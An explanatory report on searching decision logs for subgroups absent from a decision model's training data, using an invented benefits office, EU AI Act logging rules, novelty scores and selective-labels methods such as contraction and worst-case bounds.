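# Using decision logs to find subgroups a model was never trained on

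## What a decision log records

Public agencies, banks, insurers and health services use statistical models to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a policy or a place in a care programme. Many keep a decision log, which records for each case the facts that went into the model, the model's result, the decision that followed and any later change to that decision. Organisations use these logs for audits and complaints. An analyst can also search them for groups of people who may have been missing from the model's training data, and try to find out whether the model performs poorly for those groups. What the analyst can find depends on what the log contains.

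A decision model is a model whose score decides, or helps to decide, what happens to a person. Developers build it from training data, which are past cases for which the organisation already has both the facts and the answer. During training, a program adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. When the organisation then applies the model to a new case, the model returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is that, for instance, a borrower will repay or an applicant qualifies for a benefit.

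An organisation turns scores into recommendations by choosing a threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes. The threshold is a policy choice, and moving it changes who is refused even though the model stays the same. Some organisations apply the recommendation automatically, while in others a member of staff reads it first and may override it, meaning they make a different decision.

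### An invented benefits office

This report uses an invented benefits office as its example throughout. The office trains a model on 50,000 past cases, none of which involved platform workers, people who find work such as food delivery through an app and whose pay varies from week to week. In its first year, the model handles 100,000 applications, and the office refuses 20,000 of them. Platform workers submit 1,000 of the applications, and the office refuses 400 of these, a refusal rate of 40 per cent compared with 20 per cent overall.

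Applicants appeal one refusal in ten, and platform workers appeal at the same rate. There are 2,000 appeals in total, including 40 from platform workers. Of all the appeals, 1,000 succeed, including 32 of those 40. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is therefore 50 per cent overall and 80 per cent for platform workers.

The office can produce these counts only if its log has the right fields. To count the 1,000 applications, it needs a field that identifies platform workers, such as the payer's name or the interval between payments. To count the 32 successful appeals, it needs a way to link each appeal result to the original case.

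### One entry, field by field

Suppose that one of the 400 refused platform workers is a courier with one child. In the four weeks before she applied she earned €290, €180, €240 and €610. The office's software takes the latest week and multiplies it by 52/12 to get a monthly income of €2,643. For someone on a steady weekly wage this would be harmless. The average of her four weeks, €330, gives €1,430 a month, which is below the office's limit for a household of two. Her entry in the log might look like this, once every field has its content:

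| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number and time of scoring | 04417, 12 May, 10:32 |
| Inputs as the model received them | Monthly income €2,643; household of two; rent €780; paid weekly |
| Model version | 1.0 |
| Score (estimated chance that the applicant qualifies) | 0.31 |
| Threshold | 0.50 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Final decision | Refused, 14 May |
| Override and stated reason | None |
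| Appeal and result | Lodged 2 June; refusal reversed 20 September, income corrected to €1,430 |
| Later outcome | Tax record, following spring: income below the limit |

Organisations spoil the inputs more easily than any other field in the log. On appeal, the office corrects the courier's income to €1,430. If its case system overwrites the old figure, the log will show a household on €1,430 a month with a score of 0.31, and an analyst may well conclude that the model misjudges poor households. If the log keeps the original figure, the analyst can see that the model scored a household on €2,643, perhaps sensibly, and that the error was in the conversion of weekly pay. That error calls for a new formula rather than a new model, though the analyst cannot tell from one case what went wrong in the other 399. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare model for a time scored families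 on inputs that had been miscalculated in practice.

It is safest to add a correction as a new, dated line and leave the old value unchanged. The *Records guide* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists both the input data and their source among the usual contents of a record. Recording the source would distinguish a figure the courier typed from one the software calculated. But even with a perfect inputs field, platform workers look like any other employees in the log if the application form never asks how often people are paid or who pays them.

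The model version shows which model produced each score. If an office retrains its model in July and does not record versions, its yearly figures will mix two models, and good results from one can hide bad results from the other. The version should also be linked to the training data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, recommends giving each data set a unique identifier so that engineers can tell which data a model learned from. Without that link, nobody can check the claim that the 50,000 past cases included no platform workers.

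A decision log records the score, threshold and recommendation separately, although any two of them nearly determine the third. If it recorded only the recommendation, an analyst could not distinguish the courier's 0.31 from a 0.49, just below the cut-off, or a 0.02. The threshold needs its own field because it can change. Suppose the office raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 in October. An applicant who scores 0.55 would have passed in September but now fails, on the same facts and with the same model. An analyst who cannot see the threshold could mistake this policy change for a change in the applicants.

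The log needs to record both the model's recommendation and the final decision, because an override shows up only as a difference between them. Staff can override both refusals and approvals. The stated reason helps to sort these cases. "Income figure wrong" suggests an input error, whereas "exceptional hardship" may point to a discretion that the model was never meant to exercise. The word "none" in the courier's entry could mean that a caseworker studied the file and agreed with the model, or that nobody opened the file. Recording who reviewed the case, and when, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

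A useful log records the date, grounds and result of each appeal, along with any new evidence. If an applicant wins with a document that the office did not have when it made the original decision, the reversal is weak evidence about how the model handled the original file. A blank appeal field is ambiguous because the person may not have appealed or the case may still be pending. Another body often holds the appeal results in its own system, so both systems need to use the same case number. Without that link, an office might know that 1,000 appeals had succeeded but not that 32 of them came from platform workers.

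The later outcome is the closest thing in the log to a check on the decision. For the courier, it is a tax record that arrives the following spring. The outcome field stays empty for most refused applicants because the office stops tracking people after refusing them.

### What EU law requires

Part of this record-keeping will become a legal duty in the European Union. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Such a system is still high-risk if a caseworker stands between the model and the applicant. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification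 of the system as high-risk".

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, an unofficial copy of the Act, includes a definition under which a public authority can be a provider. The invented office trained its own model and uses it, so it has both sets of duties.

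*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. That list includes the identity of the people who verified a match. The Act does not explicitly require a benefits office to log the score, the threshold or the model version.

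Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention overrides or appeals. It could be read more broadly, because a caseworker's departure from the recommendation is plainly relevant to monitoring how the system operates. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions do not satisfy the article where people and systems work together, because many serious failures arise from how staff delegate to the system and oversee it. This is a scholarly interpretation and is not legally binding.

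One example in the Spanish guide, which is also non-binding, supports the same conclusion. For a system that assesses employees for promotion, AESIA suggests logging the decision taken after each assessment and the justification for it. None of the guide's examples has a field for appeals. The best current reading seems to be that the Act does not expressly require records of overrides or appeals, but that its stated purposes give a fair argument for logging overrides and a weaker one for logging appeals, because appeals happen largely outside the system.

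The retention rules cover only logs that the system generates automatically and that the organisation controls. They may not cover a reason that a caseworker types into a separate case file, or a ruling held by an appeal body. Article 19 binds providers and *Article 26*, also on the Commission's site, binds deployers. Both must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

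Six months is a short time for this kind of analysis. If applications arrive evenly, an office that deletes entries at the minimum age will finish its first year with about 50,000 of the 100,000 entries, including about 500 of the 1,000 from platform workers. It could delete the courier's entry on 12 November, months before her tax record arrives. AESIA advises that organisations must not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises the deletion, which would protect her entry during the appeal. It would not protect the entries of similar applicants who did not appeal, and a log that keeps appealed cases longest gives a distorted picture of the rest.

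Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also tell people who are subject to a high-risk system that it is being used. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that those data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty applies to the data the office feeds into the model, not to the training data, which other provisions cover. Under *Article 72* in the Commission's edition, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. Neither article expressly requires anyone to look for groups that were missing from the training data.

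Someone looking for subgroups missing from the training data may need facts that the decision log lacks, such as ethnicity or disability, which data protection law treats as specially sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now allows deployers as well as providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The Omnibus states that this permission does not oblige deployers to carry out such checks.

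The Omnibus also postponed the main duties, largely because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter, but it did delay the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

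Operators of systems already in use have more time to comply. If the invented office puts its model into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 because it is a public authority. A private lender with an equally old and unchanged model has no deadline.

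## What it means for a model never to have been trained on a subgroup

A subgroup is a set of cases that share describable features, whether or not anyone named it in advance. A subgroup's share of the training data and its share of the log show how the model's training relates to it. In the example of the invented benefits office, platform workers make up 0 per cent of the 50,000 training cases and 1 per cent of the 100,000 cases in the log.

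An unrepresented subgroup is one with no cases, or almost none, in the training data of a particular version of the model. Its share of the log shows how many people the gap affects and whether the group is new, but is not part of the definition. A subgroup with 10 cases in the office's training data and 20 in its log is unrepresented but not new, because it was equally rare before. If the office retrains its model on data that include 500 platform workers, platform workers are still unrepresented for version 1.0 but not for version 2.0.

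Deciding whether a dataset has "almost none" of a group requires a threshold. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) call a group uncovered if it has fewer cases than a chosen threshold, and suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb. They tested the idea on records of 6,889 people that the newsroom ProPublica had collected to investigate a tool for predicting reoffending. A simple model trained on these data had an overall accuracy of 76 per cent. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, the model's accuracy for Hispanic women in the test data was below 50 per cent. Accuracy for this group rose as they put 20, 40, 60 and then 80 of the women back, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76 per cent.

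The test set contained only 20 Hispanic women, so each one moved the result by five percentage points. The direction of the result is believable, but the sample is too small to trust the exact figures. When the researchers also removed women and men of "other races", accuracy fell to 39 per cent for the women and 59 per cent for the men. They attributed the difference to how closely each group resembled the people who remained in the data.

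Developers cannot protect an overlooked group by training the model to do well on the groups they know about. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows mathematically that such training gives no direct control over errors in an omitted group and can leave that group worse off than ordinary training would.

### No cases in 50,000

The absence of platform workers from the training data also limits how common they can have been among earlier applicants. If their share was p, the chance that 50,000 randomly drawn cases would include none of them is (1 − p)^50,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/50,000, or 0.006 per cent. This follows the rule of three, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 3/n for the share after n cases with no hits. At 0.006 per cent, the office would expect about 6 platform workers in 100,000 applications.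 It received 1,000, at least 167 times as many as the earlier population would have produced.

The calculation assumes that the training cases are a random draw from earlier applicants. Suppose instead that a programmer dropped every file without a fixed monthly salary before training the model. Platform workers might then have been applying for years, and the limit of 0.006 per cent would not hold for earlier applicants. Platform workers would still be unrepresented, because the model would have had none of their files to learn from.

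### Groups that are easily mistaken for unrepresented ones

A model can do poorly on a subgroup that is present but rare in its training data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model for reading chest X-rays did consistently worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who made up a small part of its training data. Developers can at least measure a problem like this before release, and they have some examples to train on. If the benefits office had 50 platform workers among its 50,000 training cases, it could count each of them ten times during training to match their 1 per cent share of the log, but it could not do this if it had no such cases.

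New combinations of familiar features are surprisingly common. In the reoffending data, Asudeh and colleagues looked at sex, age band, race and marital status, which give 224 possible combinations. Each value on its own, such as "widowed" or "Hispanic", had at least 10 cases, but 19 pairs of values had fewer than 10. The data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times. A model can still judge such people by what it has learned about widowed people and Hispanic people separately, which works if the two features do not affect each other much.

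A combination of features with no training cases is an unrepresented subgroup, but the label is useful only if the combination is common enough in the log to matter. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so 50,000 training cases leave at least 95 per cent of them empty. Some of the empty combinations are also impossible in practice. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a domain expert to pick out the gaps that matter. They also list only the broadest gaps, so if the data contains no widowed Hispanics, the list has no separate entries for widowed Hispanic men and women.

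A familiar subgroup can also start to have different outcomes. Suppose that cleaners make up 2 per cent of both the training data and the log, and that the office starts to count their yearly bonus as income. Some cleaners who would have qualified last year no longer do, although every recorded feature is the same. The model is now wrong about them, but the training data did include cleaners, and comparing its inputs with those in the log will not reveal the problem. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that, without outcomes, an analyst can identify only changes in the inputs.

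The hardest group to find is one that cannot be identified from the recorded features. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. A single label covers several distinct kinds of case, and the model does badly on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", which includes solid and subsolid tumours. It reports performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

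In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. They grouped the images by appearance and by the model's predictions. Accuracy was below 60 per cent in some groups and about 90 per cent in most. No group defined by the recorded attributes had accuracy that low, and the researchers' groups did not correspond to age, sex or ethnicity.

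An X-ray image contains details that nobody has written down, so a program can still find a group that isn't recorded in the patient's file. A benefits log usually has no such extra detail. Without a field such as the payer's name, the office cannot tell whether platform workers were missing from training, because thousands of them might have been recorded as "employed".

### How to check for absence

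If an analyst already has a group in mind and both data sets have a field that identifies it, counting is enough.

If nobody has named the group, the analyst can train a classifier, a second model, to tell training cases from log cases. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the procedure. The analyst labels each case by source, splits both data sets in half, trains the classifier on one half and tests it on the other. With equal numbers from each source, a classifier that can't distinguish them will be right about half the time, and a statistical test shows whether it does better than chance. The analyst can then rank the log cases by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the log, and read the top ones.

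For a small group, the ranking is more useful than the test. Suppose the office compares its 50,000 training cases with 50,000 log cases, 500 of them from platform workers. The half kept for testing has 25,000 cases from each source, including 250 from platform workers. A classifier that picks out all 250 and assigns every other case to the training data is right 25,250 times out of 50,000, or 50.5 per cent, which is only about two standard errors above chance. With a tenth as many cases, the accuracy would be the same, but the test could not distinguish it from chance. With either sample size, the platform workers would be at the top of the ranking.

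The analyst should first remove fields that differ between the two data sets for reasons unrelated to new groups. A classifier given the application date can separate the data sets perfectly without finding any new group, and general wage inflation can have a similar effect.

The classifier also provides a density ratio, which is how common a kind of case is in the log divided by how common it is in the training data. If s is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a case comes from the log, then

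density ratio = s / (1 − s) × (training cases / log cases),

where the last two numbers count the cases used to train the classifier. With equal numbers, an s of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and an s of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, which means that such cases are four times as common in the log. For platform workers the ratio is infinite, because their share of the training data is zero. A real classifier will return some large finite number instead, but whether it returns 200 or 5,000 depends mostly on its settings.

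A simpler novelty score is the distance from a log case to the nearest training cases. The analyst puts the features on a common scale, so that €100 of rent does not count for more than an extra child, and then averages the distance to, say, the five closest training cases. To judge whether a distance is large, the analyst can compare it with the distances between training cases.

All these checks depend on which fields the analyst includes. The model scored the courier as if she earned €610 every week. A training case with that steady wage and the same household and rent would have the same inputs, so her distance to the nearest training case could be zero. She stands out only if the analyst adds a field the model did not use, such as the payer's name or the gap between her lowest and highest weekly pay.

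A model can be confident about people unlike those it was trained on, so its confidence can be a poor novelty score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that confidence measures whether a case looks unusual to the model, which is different from whether it comes from a new population. *CCD* (2026) compared novelty scores on 14 tables of data. On four of them, confidence ranked a new case as more novel than a familiar one only 13 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random ranking. The model was therefore usually more certain about the new cases than about the familiar ones. A score based on distance reached 77 to 87 per cent on the same tables.

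### When the training data are unavailable

An organisation that buys its model may never receive the training data. It can still send the supplier a description of the group and ask how many training records match, or ask the supplier to run the classifier and return only the results. Neither requires the supplier to hand over personal records.

A supplier might also share a small sample of the training data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) presents a novelty score that performed as well with 1 per cent of the training data as with all of it, although the tests used images. But a small sample is much weaker evidence than the full data that a subgroup is absent. If a 1 per cent sample of the office's training data, 500 cases, contained no platform workers, the rule of three would show only that their share was probably below 0.6 per cent.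 The full data could still include up to 300 of them.

The organisation can compare older log entries with newer ones without the supplier's help. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) trains a classifier to tell older data from newer data, which it can do no better than chance if nothing has changed. This method can find groups that arrive after the model goes into use, but it would probably miss the platform workers. If their applications were spread evenly over the year, about 83 arrived in the first month, and they would make up as large a share of the older entries as of the newer ones. Applications from before the model was introduced would make a better comparison, if the office still has them.

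### Loan applicants whom earlier lenders refused

A group can have many records in an archive and still be missing from the training data. In credit scoring, for example, a lender trains its model on past loans because it knows whether those borrowers repaid. It may also hold 5,000 old, complete applications from people with no credit history. If earlier lenders refused them all, none of these people has a repayment record, and the lender cannot train the model on their applications in the ordinary way. The count in the definition should therefore include only cases with a known outcome.

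Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference. They estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add those applicants to the training data, using the estimates as labels. The method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) draws random samples of refused applicants, scores them with a simple model and labels only those with very high or very low scores. The final credit model uses a different algorithm, which reduces the risk of amplifying the simple model's bias.

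After this step, the training data may contain thousands of people with no credit history, but each of their recorded outcomes is a guess based on other people. If people with no credit history repay for different reasons than those other people do, the new model will learn the wrong pattern. It seems safer to keep calling the group unrepresented until some of its members have received loans and either repaid or defaulted.

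The count can also mislead when a lender accepted a few members of the group. Suppose it approved 200 of the 5,000 because a relative guaranteed the loan. The training data then include people with no credit history, but only those with a guarantor. Unless the lender recorded guarantors, an analyst cannot tell that the unrepresented subgroup is the 4,800 who had none.

### Whether novelty predicts error

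The benefits office's model was never trained on platform workers, but this does not show that it is wrong about them. Their eligibility might depend on income, household size and rent in the same way as everyone else's. Their higher refusal rate does not show that the model is wrong either, because they might qualify less often.

Research on this question has concentrated on images and text, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that tabular data, the kind in a decision log, have received comparatively little attention. The most direct test comes from Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*. They used models that developers train in advance on millions of artificial tables and that can then make predictions from a user's own table without further training. The researchers gave the model one kind of case to learn from and tested it on another. They also ran several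 novelty scores on batches of 128 new cases, with the alarm set so that batches of familiar cases would trigger it about 5 per cent of the time. These are the results for the seven ordinary tables:

| Familiar cases | New cases | Accuracy on familiar cases | Accuracy on new cases | Alarms from distance score | Alarms from classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the 1994 US census | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
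| Emergency hospital admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Card holders with a university education | Card holders with graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Workers in one US state | Workers in another | 79.9% | 76.8% | 77% | 90% |
| Bank sales calls, May–August 2008 | Calls, October–November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% | 100% | 68% |
| Heart patients in Cleveland | Patients in Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% | 99% | 100% |
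| Forest at 2,000–2,500 m | Forest above 3,000 m | 90.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

The distance score raised an alarm every time for both women, on whom the model was more accurate than on men, and high-altitude forest, on which it was almost always wrong. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only if more or fewer cases fall where the model makes mistakes, whereas a novelty score responds to any change in the mix of cases. If the model happens to be right about a new group, the score can be very high even though there is no harm.

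The women in the census data are therefore a clear example of an unrepresented subgroup on which a model does well. But high accuracy can hide errors in a group whose members mostly have the same outcome. If nine in ten have a low income, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every high earner.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a monitor that is meant to respond to harm. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while staying correct on familiar ones. If this is easy, the new cases probably lie outside what the model has learned. The monitor raised no alarm for the women in any run, but it raised one in at least 92 per cent of runs for the planned admissions and the later bank calls. The researchers count both as harmless because accuracy either rose or fell by less than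 4.8 points. That is generous for the bank calls, where the error rate rose from 9.8 to 14.1 per cent.

*TabMF* (2026) reports a more favourable result across nine tasks from TableShift, a collection of tables with real changes in population. The distance between the old and new data closely tracked the average loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.933. But nine tasks is a small sample, and ranking tasks well does not show whether a model serves a particular new group badly. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still gives some reason to expect a loss, because all nine models it tested on three TableShift tables became less accurate on the new population.

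A high novelty score is therefore a good reason to check a group, but you need the correct answers to tell whether the model misjudges it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend getting those answers for the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and comparing them with the model's predictions. The benefits office would have to find out whether platform workers actually qualified, including the 400 it refused, most of whom have an empty outcome field.

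## What counts as an error when most outcomes are never seen

The benefits office makes an error when it refuses someone who qualifies or approves someone who does not. To count these errors, an analyst has to know whether each applicant qualified, but the log does not show this for most refused applicants. Of the 400 platform workers whom the office refused, 40 have an appeal result, and the field is blank for the other 360.

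### Selective labels

Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, approves the 7,000 with the highest scores and refuses the rest. Two years later, 6,650 of the borrowers have repaid and 350 have defaulted, so 5 per cent of the approvals were mistakes. The lender cannot tell how many of its 3,000 refusals were mistakes, because the applicants it refused never had a loan to repay or default on.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the true outcome of a case. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. A closely related problem in medicine has long been called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective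 Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients have the definitive test.

Selective labels can make a badly served subgroup look well served. Suppose 200 of the lender's applicants have no credit history, and the lender approves 10 of them, who all repay. The model's visible record for this group is perfect, even if most of the 190 rejected applicants would have repaid too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on real credit models which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

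Retraining on the new outcomes does not fix this, because those outcomes come from the same approvals. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a range of models would accept only one type of applicant, and every applicant of that type succeeds. The decision-maker therefore sees only successes and learns nothing about other applicants.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a refused applicant's outcome can be missing. The outcome may exist but be hidden, or it may exist only if the applicant is accepted. The courier's entitlement is hidden. Whether she qualified on 12 May did not depend on what the office decided, so someone can still work it out from her payslips. A refused borrower has no loan to repay, and no file shows whether they would have repaid one.

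### Late outcomes and outcomes that the decision changed

Approved cases have no outcome at first either, and bad outcomes often arrive before good ones. Six months into a batch of 1,000 two-year loans, a lender might have 40 defaults and 960 loans still open. Counting only the finished loans gives a default rate of 100 per cent, while counting the open loans as repaid gives a rate of 4 per cent that can only rise. It is safer to treat the outcomes of open loans as unknown and to compare groups when their loans are the same age. Otherwise a group that began applying last autumn will look better than it is, because its loans have had less time to default.

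A decision can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose the courier had not appealed, and had taken a second job after the refusal. Her income for the year might then exceed the limit, and judging by the tax record, the office would appear to have been right about her in May. The analyst needs her income for the weeks before the decision rather than her total for the year.

When a model flags a patient as high risk, nurses may visit her daily and keep her well, which makes the flag look mistaken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which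 it describes as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases, an analyst can study a strict person's refusals through a lenient person's approvals. Suppose the lender assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two loan officers:

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 900 | 90 | 810 |
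| Strict officer | 700 | 49 | 651 |

Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would approve, plus 200 more, those 200 account for 41 extra defaults and 159 extra repayments. So about 80 per cent of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse would repay their loans.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same variation to test a model, with a method they call contraction. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 approvals, has the model refuse the 200 it rates as riskiest, and counts the defaults among the remaining 700. If there are 35, the model has done better than the strict officer, who also approved 700 and had 49 defaults. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, and the method allows for officers who relied on impressions they never wrote down. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple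 Decision-makers* (2023), studies of bail records used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

Contraction cannot test a model that approves more people than the most lenient officer does, because the 100 applicants whom that officer refused have no outcomes. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses extrapolation to go further. A "supremely lenient" judge would release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper estimates that rate by extending the trend among the most lenient real judges. In the loan example, the default rate among approved applicants rises from 7 per cent at an approval rate of 70 per cent to 10 per cent at an approval rate of 90 per cent. A straight line through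 those two points gives a default rate of 11.5 per cent when everyone is approved, but two points are not enough to show whether the trend is straight.

In New York City bail records, Arnold and colleagues' corrected algorithm had a mean squared error (a standard measure of how far predictions are from outcomes) 12.1 per cent lower than a conventional algorithm's.

These comparisons require cases to reach decision-makers roughly at random, and the loan officers' figures also assume that the officers differ only in lenience. That assumption fails if a careless officer approves many people but refuses some whom the strict officer would accept. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* discusses a study of radiologists in which those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If the radiologists had differed only in strictness, those who wrongly diagnosed it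 more often would have missed it less often.

If the benefits office follows one model with one threshold, it may have no lenient decision-maker to learn from. It could instead use a change of threshold, such as the October rise from 0.50 to 0.60. People who scored between 0.50 and 0.60 in September received benefits, and their tax records will later show how many of them qualified. This works only if the September and October applicants are alike. It also provides no information about people who scored below 0.50, such as the courier, who scored 0.31.

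### Approving a few cases at random

A lender can also obtain the missing outcomes by lending to a small share of the applicants it would refuse, chosen by lottery. If it approves 150 of its 3,000 refused applicants and 90 repay, about 60 per cent of all 3,000 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The log has to record which approvals came from the lottery, or later analysts will mistake them for ordinary ones.

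In this example, the lottery would lead to 60 defaults. It would also include only about 10 of the 190 refused applicants with no credit history, too few to say much about them. The lender can give that group a higher chance of being picked, as long as it records the chances and corrects for them when it estimates the overall rate.

In some settings a lottery is hard to defend. A judge can hardly release defendants at random, and a public office may have no legal power to pay people it believes are not entitled. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a milder experiment in which a person still makes every decision, and chance determines only whether that person sees the model's recommendation. This reveals some outcomes that would have stayed hidden if the recommendation were always shown or never shown, but none for people who would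 be refused in both cases.

### Worst-case bounds

Without lenient officers or a lottery, an analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes or accept a range of possible answers. The usual assumption is that refused applicants would have turned out like approved applicants with the same recorded features. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this approach gives an exact answer only if the recorded features account for who was selected and every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. The first condition fails if staff acted on something they did not record, and the second fails if a subgroup is always refused. Some researchers, including De-Arteaga (2018), instead use consistent decisions by experts in place of the missing outcomes.

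Worst-case bounds need neither assumption. The analyst fills in every missing outcome with the value most favourable to the model, then with the least favourable, and reports both results. The true figure must lie between them if the known outcomes are correct.

D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than its loan officers. When the model rejected someone the officers had approved, the company could check that person's repayment record. It couldn't check the model's decision to approve someone the officers had refused, because that person never received a loan.

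The width of the bounds depends on the size of the second set, the applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve. Let the harm of lending to someone who defaults be 1, and the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid be ℓ. For each person in the set, the model does worse than the officers by 1 if the person would have defaulted, and better by ℓ if the person would have repaid. If the set makes up 3 per cent of applicants, the gap between the worst and best cases is 3 per cent × (1 + ℓ), or 6 percentage points if the two harms are equal. The gap grows with the size of the set, so a model that mostly agrees with past decisions is much easier to evaluate than one that departs from them.

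For the 400 refused platform workers, count a refusal as wrong if an appeal overturned it and as right if an appeal upheld it. That gives 32 wrong refusals, 8 right ones and 360 unknown. If all 360 were right, the error rate among refusals is

32 / 400 = 8 per cent.

If all 360 were wrong, it is

(32 + 360) / 400 = 98 per cent.

Across the whole office, appeals overturned 1,000 of the 20,000 refusals, and 18,000 people did not appeal, so the same calculation puts the share of wrong refusals between 5 and 95 per cent. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so these counts alone cannot show that refusals of platform workers are wrong more often than refusals in general.

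Approvals are even harder to check, because nobody appeals against receiving a benefit. If the office has verified none of its 600 approvals of platform workers, the error rate for all 1,000 decisions could be between 3.2 and 99.2 per cent.

An analyst can narrow a range by stating how different the unseen cases could plausibly be. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, develops bounds of this kind. If the office assumes that unappealed refusals of platform workers are wrong at most half as often as appealed ones, so at most 40 per cent of the time, the upper bound falls to (32 + 144) / 400, or 44 per cent. Whether this much lower bound is valid depends entirely on who appeals and why.

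### Re-reviewing a random sample

Since a benefit applicant's entitlement exists whether or not the office recognised it, the office can go and find it. In a re-review, people who do not see the first decision make a fresh judgement of randomly drawn past cases. Suppose the office draws 100 of the 360 unappealed refusals and the reviewers find that 30 were wrong. If the same share of all 360 was wrong, that makes 108, and the estimated error rate among refusals is

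(32 + 0.30 × 360) / 400 = 140 / 400 = 35 per cent.

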